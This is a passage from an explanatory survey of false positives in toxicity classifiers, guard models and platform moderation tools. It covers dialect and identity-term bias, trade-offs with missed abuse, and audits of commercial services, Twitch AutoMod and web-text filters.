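| Founta | 22.9% | 18.3% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Combined, toxic | 30.0% | 27.7% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Combined, hate speech | 3.5% | 0.8% | 52.4% | 79.5% |

The reductions in the first three rows are very uncertain, although the trade-off looks good. The Founta test data contained only 17 AAE tweets with a harmless label, so the improvement amounts to less than one tweet per run. On the combined toxic data, the new system still flagged AAE tweets 2.8 times as often as other tweets.

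The results in the hate speech row are much worse. The system missed almost four-fifths of the AAE tweets that annotators had labelled hateful, compared with about half before. Its overall accuracy fell only from 94.3% to 94.2%, because hateful AAE tweets made up very little of the test data.

Halevy and colleagues argue that more missed abuse can be a good sign, because the second classifier may be correcting labels that were too harsh. They reviewed all 17 AAE tweets that the system got wrong in one run. Of the ten that counted as missed abuse, they considered five not toxic and could not decide about two others. The remaining three were toxic tweets that the system let through because the dialect model had wrongly identified them as AAE, and two of them attacked Black people. The review was small and done by the system's own developers, so it can't establish how many of the other misses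 were labeling errors.

They also tested whether the penalties from Kennedy and colleagues would help with AAE, where reclaimed slurs and expressions like "his ass" often cause false positives. A simpler version of the penalty raised the false positive rate for AAE from 30.0% to 39.2% on the combined toxic data, but lowered it slightly on the Founta data, from 22.9% to 20.6%. The samples are too small to show that the penalty does harm, but the results give little reason to expect a penalty on a list of words to work for a dialect.

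### Fewer false positives by catching less abuse

MinDiff, another method in the same experiment, penalises a classifier when its scores for AAE tweets are distributed differently from its scores for other tweets. On the Founta data, it reduced the AAE false positive rate from 22.9% to 8.2%, the largest reduction of any method. But the share of abusive AAE tweets that the classifier missed rose from 0.1% to 52.6%. Results varied greatly between runs, which suggests some of the trained classifiers flagged almost nothing.

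An overall score can hide a smaller version of the same problem. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) describes tests on Jigsaw comments that mention Black people. Giving some training examples more weight lowered false positives for these comments, but the classifier also caught substantially less abuse in them. Its overall score fell only from 0.910 to 0.908. A new method, which adds altered copies of misclassified comments with the opposite label, reportedly avoided this loss. Neither method did much harm for comments that mention men, where the original disparity was small.

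### Changing the instructions instead of the model

Developers who use a general-purpose language model as a moderator often can't retrain it, but they can change its instructions. In November 2026, Badhe and Tiwari's *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* presented a method that learns a short list of rules from 240 to 480 labelled examples. The moderator checks exceptions before violations and names the rule behind each decision, so the method can keep rules that correct mistakes and revise those that cause new ones.

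On 500 posts from HateXplain, the rules raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 60.2% to 68.6%. Of these posts, 137 mentioned one of eight groups and had not been labelled hate speech by annotators. The model classified 56 of the 137 (40.9%) as hate speech without the rules and 23 (16.8%) with them. Some of the 137 were offensive, so a site that also removes offensive posts might have been right to flag those.

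False positives fell from 31% to zero for posts about gay people, but only from nine to seven of the 11 posts about Jews. The same rules also improved the results of two other language models that had not been used to develop them.

On a second dataset, Social Bias Frames, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 80.0%, but the false positive rate for posts that mentioned groups rose from 7.4% to 18.5%. That is an increase from two to five of 27 posts, so chance could explain much of it. The original instructions had mostly missed implied prejudice, so the method learned more rules for finding violations, which may also have contributed to the increase. A procedure that reduces false positives on a dataset where the moderator is too strict can therefore increase them on one where it is too lenient.

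Because the models' weights never changed, the false positives on HateXplain must have depended partly on the instructions. The new rules may have reduced the models' reliance on group names, or they may have told the models where HateXplain's annotators drew the line between hateful and offensive posts. Swapping the group names in the posts, both with and without the new rules, would help distinguish these explanations.

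Some recent work tries to change how language models respond to AAE, but it concerns how they continue a sentence, not toxicity scores. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tests steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs. Over 2,000 pairs of possible continuations, steering made six models match AAE 18 to 24 points more often, compared with at most 10 points for prompting.

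### Why a successful fix does not identify the cause

Retraining changes many weights at once, so a disparity can shrink for reasons unrelated to the cue the developer had in mind. *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness* (Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth, 2024) compares versions of a language model trained to detect offensive posts in Social Bias Frames. Some were also trained to identify AAE, in the hope that they would stop confusing dialect with offence. Others were trained on four related tasks, such as recognising sexual language and deciding whether an offence was intentional.

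| Training tasks | False positive rate, AAE | False positive rate, other posts | Offensive AAE posts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness only | 37.2% | 19.0% | 91.8% |
| Offensiveness and dialect | 35.4% | 19.3% | 93.8% |
| Offensiveness and four related tasks | 33.1% | 18.1% | 93.4% |
| All of these | 35.3% | 18.9% | 93.5% |

Training on the four related tasks reduced false positives more than training on the dialect task did, without any dialect labels, and adding the dialect task to those four made the result worse. Testing only the first two versions would have seemed to confirm that confusion about dialect caused the false positives. A better general understanding of offensive language may have helped most with AAE because the original model made so many mistakes on it. Every alternative in the table also detected more offensive AAE posts than the original, so reducing false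 positives need not mean missing more abuse.

If the disparity remains after retraining, the result is just as hard to interpret, because the retraining may have left the reliance in place or the disparity may have had another cause. For example, in Wang and Song's test, the language model GLM flagged 13 harmless sentences about Black people, and eight of them contained reclaimed slurs. Retraining GLM to ignore the word "Black" would probably not fix those eight errors.

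Scoring counterfactual pairs before and after retraining would show whether reliance on the cue had fallen. A control like the random Wikipedia passages would help show whether the intended change was responsible for any drop. Dixon and colleagues used both for identity terms. The dialect studies by Xia, Iftimie and Zinn, Halevy, and Spliethöver compared different tweets or posts in each dialect, not matched versions of the same message.

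## Audits of moderation services and guard models in use

Outsiders can audit a commercial moderation service only by sending it text and recording the result, because they can't retrain it or look inside it. That is enough to compare error rates, swap identity terms and estimate Shapley values. One audit applied all three methods to the same five services.

### Five commercial services in 2024

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective API between March and August 2024. Their texts came from Civil Comments, HateXplain, Social Bias Frames and ToxiGen. ToxiGen contains machine-generated statements about social groups, and its hateful examples mostly avoid slurs. Each service returns scores for several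 categories, so the researchers used the highest score among the categories that best fitted each dataset.

The table gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate, in percent.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
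| Microsoft | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / 33.2 |
| Perspective API | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

The 33.2% false negative rate given for OpenAI on ToxiGen is doubtful. Its published accuracy is 70.3% and half of the texts were hateful, so the rate should be about 54%.

Measured error rates depend as much on the dataset as on the service. Perspective API wrongly flagged 3.3% of harmless texts from Civil Comments but 42.3% of those from HateXplain. Jigsaw, which develops Perspective API, published Civil Comments, so the classifier may have been trained on similar or identical comments. The researchers also kept only the Civil Comments and ToxiGen texts on which all annotators agreed, which probably made these datasets easier to classify, whereas some of the harmless labels in HateXplain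 are disputed.

Some errors come from where the threshold is set. On ToxiGen, Perspective API had an AUC of 0.83 but an accuracy of 61.6%, because it missed three-quarters of the hateful statements. A lower threshold would have caught more of them.

The researchers also compared eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ and Muslim people. Google's service did worst, with false positive rates of up to 99% on ToxiGen's statements about Jews and disabled people. Only 200 of the 400 statements about Jews were hateful, but the service flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

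Hartmann and colleagues compared groups using pinned AUC, which does not require choosing a threshold. The measure's developers found it unreliable when groups differ in how much of their data is toxic, but this audit avoided that distortion because half of the texts about each group were hateful. On ToxiGen, Google's pinned AUC was 0.76 for women but 0.50 for Muslims, 0.49 for Jews and 0.41 for disabled people, no better than guessing for the last three. OpenAI's was between 0.82 and 0.93 for every group.

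### Swapping the group's name

For the swap test, Hartmann and colleagues paired 34 terms for the eight marginalised groups with terms for a dominant group, such as "gay" with "straight" and "Muslim" with "Christian". They made 25,738 sentence pairs from Dixon's templates and 9,190 from HateXplain posts. For each pair, they subtracted the score with the marginalised group's term from the score with the dominant group's term, so a negative result means that the sentence scored higher with the marginalised group's term.

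LGBTQ terms had the largest effect, and it appeared in every service and both sets of sentences. The average was −0.24 for "gay" and −0.05 for "LGBTQ+". With a difference of 0.24, a sentence that scored 0.30 with "straight" would score 0.54 with "gay", which is above a threshold of 0.5. Amazon's service also gave clearly higher scores to sentences about Muslims and Jews, but not when the sentences were already hateful. OpenAI's service showed the smallest effects overall. Fasching and Lelkes later found large differences between groups in OpenAI's service, but they used hateful sentences and a much wider range of groups.

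The effects for women and Black people were small, and terms for Latino people often lowered the score. However, these results depend on the comparison term, because a small gap between two terms can mean that both raise the score. For example, averaged over the five services, "Being Black is fun" scored 0.31, "Being White is fun" scored 0.33, and "Being Male is fun" scored 0.18, so "Black" appears to carry a penalty when compared with "Male" but not when compared with "White".

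The pairs from HateXplain are also a poor test of false positives, because 85% came from posts labelled hateful. For pairs about Muslims, the share was 97%, leaving only about 120 harmless pairs out of 4,140. The researchers could not draw a conclusion about disability, because Dixon's templates contained no suitable terms and HateXplain provided only 31 pairs.

### Why the swaps and error rates disagree for Google

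Hartmann and colleagues expected a large effect from swapping "Muslim" for "Christian", because Google's service had performed poorly on texts about Muslims, but they did not find one. They suggest that the service may have reacted to other words common in texts about Muslims, such as "Islam". This can't be the full explanation for the HateXplain pairs, because "Islam" was one of the terms swapped there.

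Another possibility is that Google's service reacts to religion in general. Swapping one religion for another would then barely change the score, even if both versions scored far too high. The service's 16 categories include "religion and belief", "health", "finance" and "politics" as well as "toxic" and "insult". If the highest score the researchers used sometimes came from a topic category, a harmless sentence about Judaism could count as a false positive because Google had correctly identified its topic. The "health" category could have had the same effect on sentences about disability. The researchers say that Google's false positive rate stayed high in several configurations, which counts against this explanation unless all of them included topic categories.

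Replacing "Muslim" with a word unrelated to religion and reporting each category's score separately would help determine whether the service treats Jews worse than Christians. Without these tests, the 99% false positive rate shows only that this configuration was unusable for the slice.

### Shapley values for the errors

Hartmann and colleagues then used SHAP to find the words that contributed most to each service's mistakes on HateXplain and ToxiGen. This took more than a million queries. They grouped similar words, such as "woman" and "women", and averaged the SHAP values within each group.

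Identity terms ranked high among the causes of false positives. For OpenAI on ToxiGen, the top five words were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". "Gay" was also in the top five for Google, Microsoft and Perspective API on HateXplain. For Google, 26 of the top 50 words were identity terms. The lists also included "caucasian" and "christians", so the identity terms that caused false positives were not limited to those for marginalised groups.

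The researchers concluded that the services rely heavily on identity terms, but their SHAP analysis provides only limited support for this because they ran it only on errors. A harmless sentence counts as a false positive only if something in it raised the score. In ToxiGen, whose statements are about social groups, that will often be a group's name. The same name might contribute just as much in sentences that the service correctly accepted. Running SHAP on those sentences would show whether identity terms distinguish errors from correct decisions.

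Word rankings can also make the problem look larger than it is. "Queer" and "black" were among Perspective API's top five words on ToxiGen, but its false positive rate there was only 1.2%, or about 47 sentences. Wang and colleagues later found that SHAP tracked the effect of identity swaps poorly, which is another reason for caution. The swap test is better evidence of reliance on identity terms, particularly for "gay", where SHAP and the swaps agree.

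### Sorting the errors by hand

Two of the researchers also read a random 5% of the mistakes, 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives, and assigned each a likely cause. The table shows some of the results for false positives, in percent.

| Cause | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20 | 15 | 18 | 27 | 6 |
| Description of a hateful topic | 16 | 12 | 35 | 9 | 16 |
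| Slur or profanity meant harmlessly | 18 | 16 | 9 | 19 | 29 |
| Reply that opposes hate | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Reclaimed slur | 6 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Dialect | 7 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Coder considered the text hateful | 3 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Coder unsure | 10 | 13 | 17 | 9 | 11 |

The coders could see the SHAP values, so the first row does not independently confirm the SHAP results. If SHAP highlighted only the group's name in an otherwise neutral sentence, they counted the error in that row. Coders who saw only the text might have classified some of these errors differently. The two coders' agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance, and most of the sample had only one coder. Depending on the service, they considered 11% to 24% of the supposed false positives hateful or too unclear to judge.

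Dialect accounted for 1% to 7% of the false positives, at most about 65 of the 928. This share doesn't show how often the services flag harmless AAE, because it depends on how much AAE the datasets contain, which the audit did not measure. If AAE made up 1% of the harmless texts and 7% of the false positives, its false positive rate would be seven times the average. The categories also overlap, so a coder could attribute a flagged AAE post to a harmless use of a slur instead of dialect. An audit would need a set of harmless AAE posts to measure their false positive rate directly.

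The coders attributed 19% to 28% of the missed hateful texts to implicit hate and 8% to 15% to unfamiliar names for a group. The services therefore have trouble with hate that lacks the usual words, as well as with harmless texts that contain them.

### Guard models and filters on web text

Guard models have since taken over some of this work, and developers also use filters to remove unwanted text before training a language model. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters and three guard models on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two of the filters are word lists. Hatebase contains slurs, and the list they call Shutterstock contains sexual terms. The other two filters, Dolma and HateBERT, are trained classifiers.

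The researchers searched the sentences for gender and nationality terms and looked up the people named in them on Wikidata, a public database. A "transgender mention" can therefore be just a transgender person's name, with no identity term in the sentence. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | 5.7 | 3.5 |
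| Shutterstock | 48.5 | 76.8 |
| Dolma | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 |

All three guard models flagged mentions of transgender people more often. They also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Llama Guard, for example, flagged 30.1% of mentions of women and 19.4% of mentions of men. However, Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged mentions of nonbinary people slightly less often than mentions of men.

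Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they are not the models' flag rates on ordinary web text. On 257,210 sentences from the same pages that no filter had flagged, each guard model classified only between 1.5% and 4.2% as unsafe. The researchers did not compare transgender and cisgender mentions in that larger set.

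Selecting sentences this way can create a gap in flag rates between groups. Over three-quarters of the transgender mentions contained a word from the sexual list, compared with about half of the cisgender mentions. If MD-Judge ignored gender but flagged 60.5% of sentences with a listed word and 7.1% of the others, it would flag 33.0% of the cisgender mentions and 48.1% of the transgender ones, exactly the published figures. For Llama Guard, the difference in listed words can explain at most about three-quarters of the gap. Even if it flagged only sentences with a listed word, its predicted rate for transgender mentions would be 34.0%, below the actual 38.1%.

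The calculation doesn't prove that sexual vocabulary caused the gaps. It also doesn't show that the models are fair, because word lists of this kind can include identity terms and harmless words for body parts. If the list contains words for transgender people, some of the "sexual vocabulary" is itself an identity cue. Replacing "transgender" with "cisgender" in the same sentences would separate these explanations.

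The selection makes the results by region even harder to interpret. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions. But 99.3% of the Central American sentences also contained a word from the sexual list. Most of these sentences may come from one kind of page, such as adverts for sexual services, which appear elsewhere in the data.

### Would people have kept the flagged sentences?

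Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students to judge 500 of the sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of those flagged by filters and 91.3% of those flagged by guard models. The researchers conclude that most of these systems' removals are unnecessary.

These percentages probably overstate the error rate. The sample deliberately included extra sentences on which the filters and guard models disagreed, and a sentence is more likely to be harmful when several systems flag it. The students and guard models also applied different criteria. The students weighed the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, whereas each guard model applied its developer's policy. Llama Guard's policy, for example, covers privacy and intellectual property, and these categories accounted for over two-thirds of its flags on sentences that had passed the filters.

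Two students are too few to represent public opinion, as the researchers acknowledge. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, but they usually chose to keep the text, so much of that agreement could be due to chance. After correcting for chance, their agreement was 0.46. The exercise is good evidence that people and guard models can disagree about removal, but it doesn't show how often the models misapply their own policies.

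### Harmless statements about groups in Safety-Flag

A benchmark with labels for harmless text avoids some of these problems. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, September 2026) combines about 200 texts from each of seven existing datasets, half of them harmful. The ToxiGen portion contains 100 harmless statements about groups, each rated as not toxic by people. Hu asked six open general-purpose language models, all older than the current generation, whether to flag each text. The table compares ToxiGen with ToxiChat, a set of conversations.

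| Model | Harmless ToxiGen texts flagged | Harmful ToxiGen texts missed | Harmless ToxiChat texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 1% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 61% | 0% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33% | 2% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 19% | 5% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12% | 28% | 4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1% | 72% | 2% |

One harmless statement described coming out to one's parents as hard but freeing. Llama and Mistral flagged it, and Gemma did not.

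Llama's 94% is weak evidence of reliance on identity terms, because the model flagged nearly everything. There is more reason to suspect Mistral and Gemma of it, since both flagged far more harmless statements about groups than harmless conversations. However, the two datasets differ in many other ways, and Mistral flagged 65% of the harmless texts in another of the seven datasets. Hu does not report results by group or dialect, so readers can't tell from the benchmark which groups' names, if any, raised the scores.

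Hu also tested four guard models. Across six of the datasets, their average false positive rates ranged from 3.8% for ShieldGemma to 18.7% for Aegis, compared with 32.9% for the general-purpose models. The guard models with the lowest rates missed many harmful texts, 50.2% for ShieldGemma and 34.5% for Llama Guard. WildGuard had the best balance, with a false positive rate of 13.1% and 10.9% of harmful texts missed, but its training data overlapped with one of the datasets.

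The results for general-purpose models also depend on the prompt. Each model chose option A to flag a text or option B to leave it. On a dataset of harmless requests that sound dangerous, swapping the two letters reduced Llama's false positive rate from 97% to 33%. A site using the same model with another prompt could therefore get very different results, so an auditor who wants to know how that site treats its users needs the site's own prompt.

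### Testing Twitch from inside a private channel

Auditors who test a platform's own moderation tool don't have to guess its settings. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited AutoMod, which holds back chat messages on the streaming site Twitch. They set up channels nobody else could see and sent more than 107,000 comments from automated accounts. One account recorded the messages that appeared in the chat, and another recorded those AutoMod stopped, along with the reason. They used the strictest setting for discrimination and slurs unless they were testing a different one.

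| Dataset | Hateful messages flagged | Other messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 6% | 3% |

AutoMod flagged hateful and harmless messages equally often in DynaHate, a dataset of examples designed to fool hate speech classifiers. Nearly three-quarters of the harmless messages it flagged contained profanity.

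To test AutoMod's reliance on slurs, Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive messages that it had missed, none of which contained slurs, and replaced the groups' names with slurs. AutoMod then blocked all 110. This shows that the slurs changed its decisions. The original misses were errors, but the test doesn't show an error in the new decisions, because a slur makes an offensive message worse.

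In a second test, the researchers chose 20 sensitive expressions from Social Bias Frames and had GPT-4o write harmless sentences around them that were educational or empowering. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Many of these blocks conflict with Twitch's own guidelines, which allow some words that might otherwise break its rules when the user clearly means them in an empowering or affectionate way.

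The 89.5% applies to expressions that the researchers picked for their sensitivity, so it is not AutoMod's false positive rate for harmless messages about groups. On ToxiGen, whose harmless messages are also about groups, that rate was only 2%. AutoMod seems to react mainly to particular sensitive words, and much less to ordinary identity terms. It did, however, hold back "All LGBTQ people should live freely", giving "sexuality, sex, or gender" as the reason, and it let through a message saying that trans students should have their own class so they would "not gross me out".

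The researchers also found a moderation stage that Twitch had not documented. Some messages neither appeared in the chat nor showed up among AutoMod's decisions. Most contained slurs, so the researchers suspect that Twitch removes certain messages before AutoMod sees them. The missing messages included 54.8% of the hateful messages about sex, sexuality and gender, but only 1.5% of the misogynistic ones. An audit that recorded only whether messages appeared in the chat would have wrongly attributed these removals to AutoMod.

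### Evidence from platforms' users

Researchers need to know how moderation systems handle people's own posts as well as chosen test messages. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, examined toxicity scoring in light of research on "mock impoliteness". Some LGBTQ people exchange playful insults, partly to prepare for real hostility. A classifier that treats these insults as sincere will penalise a friendly exchange. Hartmann and colleagues cite the work as evidence that Perspective API flags too much LGBTQ speech.

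Scoring drag queens' tweets after publication does not show that Twitter removed them. It also compares different kinds of speech, so insults in the tweets could raise the scores even if the classifier ignored every identity term.

On one neighbourhood-based social network, five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent language models, disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being targets of racism. The name of a racial group may not be the cause, because such posts may also quote insults or describe violence. Human users also flagged these posts disproportionately, so replacing the algorithms would not solve the whole problem, and a classifier trained on users' reports could learn the same pattern.

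In mid-2019, researchers at Facebook, which owns Instagram, studied an automated system for disabling Instagram accounts. Users whose activity suggested that they were Black were about 50% more likely to lose their accounts than users who appeared to be white, according to current and former employees who spoke to NBC News. The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors* reports that, according to the employees, managers told them to stop the research.

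According to the summary in The Daily Beast's *FB Execs Ignored Research Showing Instagram’s Algorithm Banned Black Users Much More*, the 50% figure came from a test of proposed rules. Instagram later adopted a modified version that its own researchers were not allowed to test. The company called the original method flawed. The figure therefore doesn't measure the disparity under the rules Instagram eventually used.

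Even for the proposed rules, the 50% figure is a relative increase with no published baseline. It could mean 15 disabled accounts in every 10,000 instead of 10, or 150 instead of 100. The system was one step in handling reports of bullying and harassment, so differences in how often other users reported Black users could have contributed to the increase. The researchers also inferred race from users' activity, which may have put some users in the wrong group. The finding is a good reason to investigate further, but it does not show that a text classifier relied on dialect or identity terms.

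In November 2021, Facebook's parent company, Meta, said it would look into whether its platforms treat users differently by race. MPR News' *Facebook will examine whether it treats Black users differently* (2021) reports that Black users had complained that the company removed their posts about racism under its hate speech rules.

### What outsiders cannot see

An outside audit usually covers only one part of a moderation system. An auditor needs to know a site's threshold to determine which posts it would remove. Of the five services that Hartmann and colleagues tested, only Perspective API gave customers guidance on choosing a threshold. Google told customers to define and test their own. The audit's false positive rates therefore apply to the researchers' configuration, and a site using the same service may have much higher or lower rates.

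Human review can also change the outcome. AutoMod holds messages for a channel's moderators to review, so some of the harmless sentences in the Twitch test might have appeared after a short delay. Someone who sees that a post has disappeared usually can't tell whether a classifier, a moderator or user reports caused it.

Vendors often don't disclose the version of the model either. In 2024, Google's documentation gave a model name (PaLM 2) and a date, OpenAI's gave only a date, and Amazon, Microsoft and Jigsaw disclosed neither. Hartmann and colleagues repeated their error-rate and swap tests about three months after the first round and got consistent results. This suggests that the services did not change much in that time, but the results don't cover the versions that customers use in late 2026. Perspective API will close on 31 December, and the tests can't be repeated on it after that.

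Audits also take time and money, and they can break a platform's rules. Several services charge for each query. The SHAP tests of Perspective API and Microsoft's service took two weeks of continuous requests at the permitted speed. Twitch repeatedly banned the accounts Shukla and colleagues used, so they had to create 30 developer accounts. Their test messages also violated Twitch's terms of service, though they argue that a US court ruling protects such research.

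David Hartmann said in a 2025 Weizenbaum Institute interview, *Lost in Content Moderation*, that it had been nearly impossible to assess what Facebook, Instagram and TikTok take down. He hoped that the European Union's Digital Services Act would help, because it gives approved researchers a right to data from very large platforms. According to the 2025 audit, that right covers Google as a large platform, but not Jigsaw's moderation service. To connect a classifier's behaviour to what happened to a post, researchers would need the post, its score, the threshold and model version at the time, and any decision by a human reviewer.
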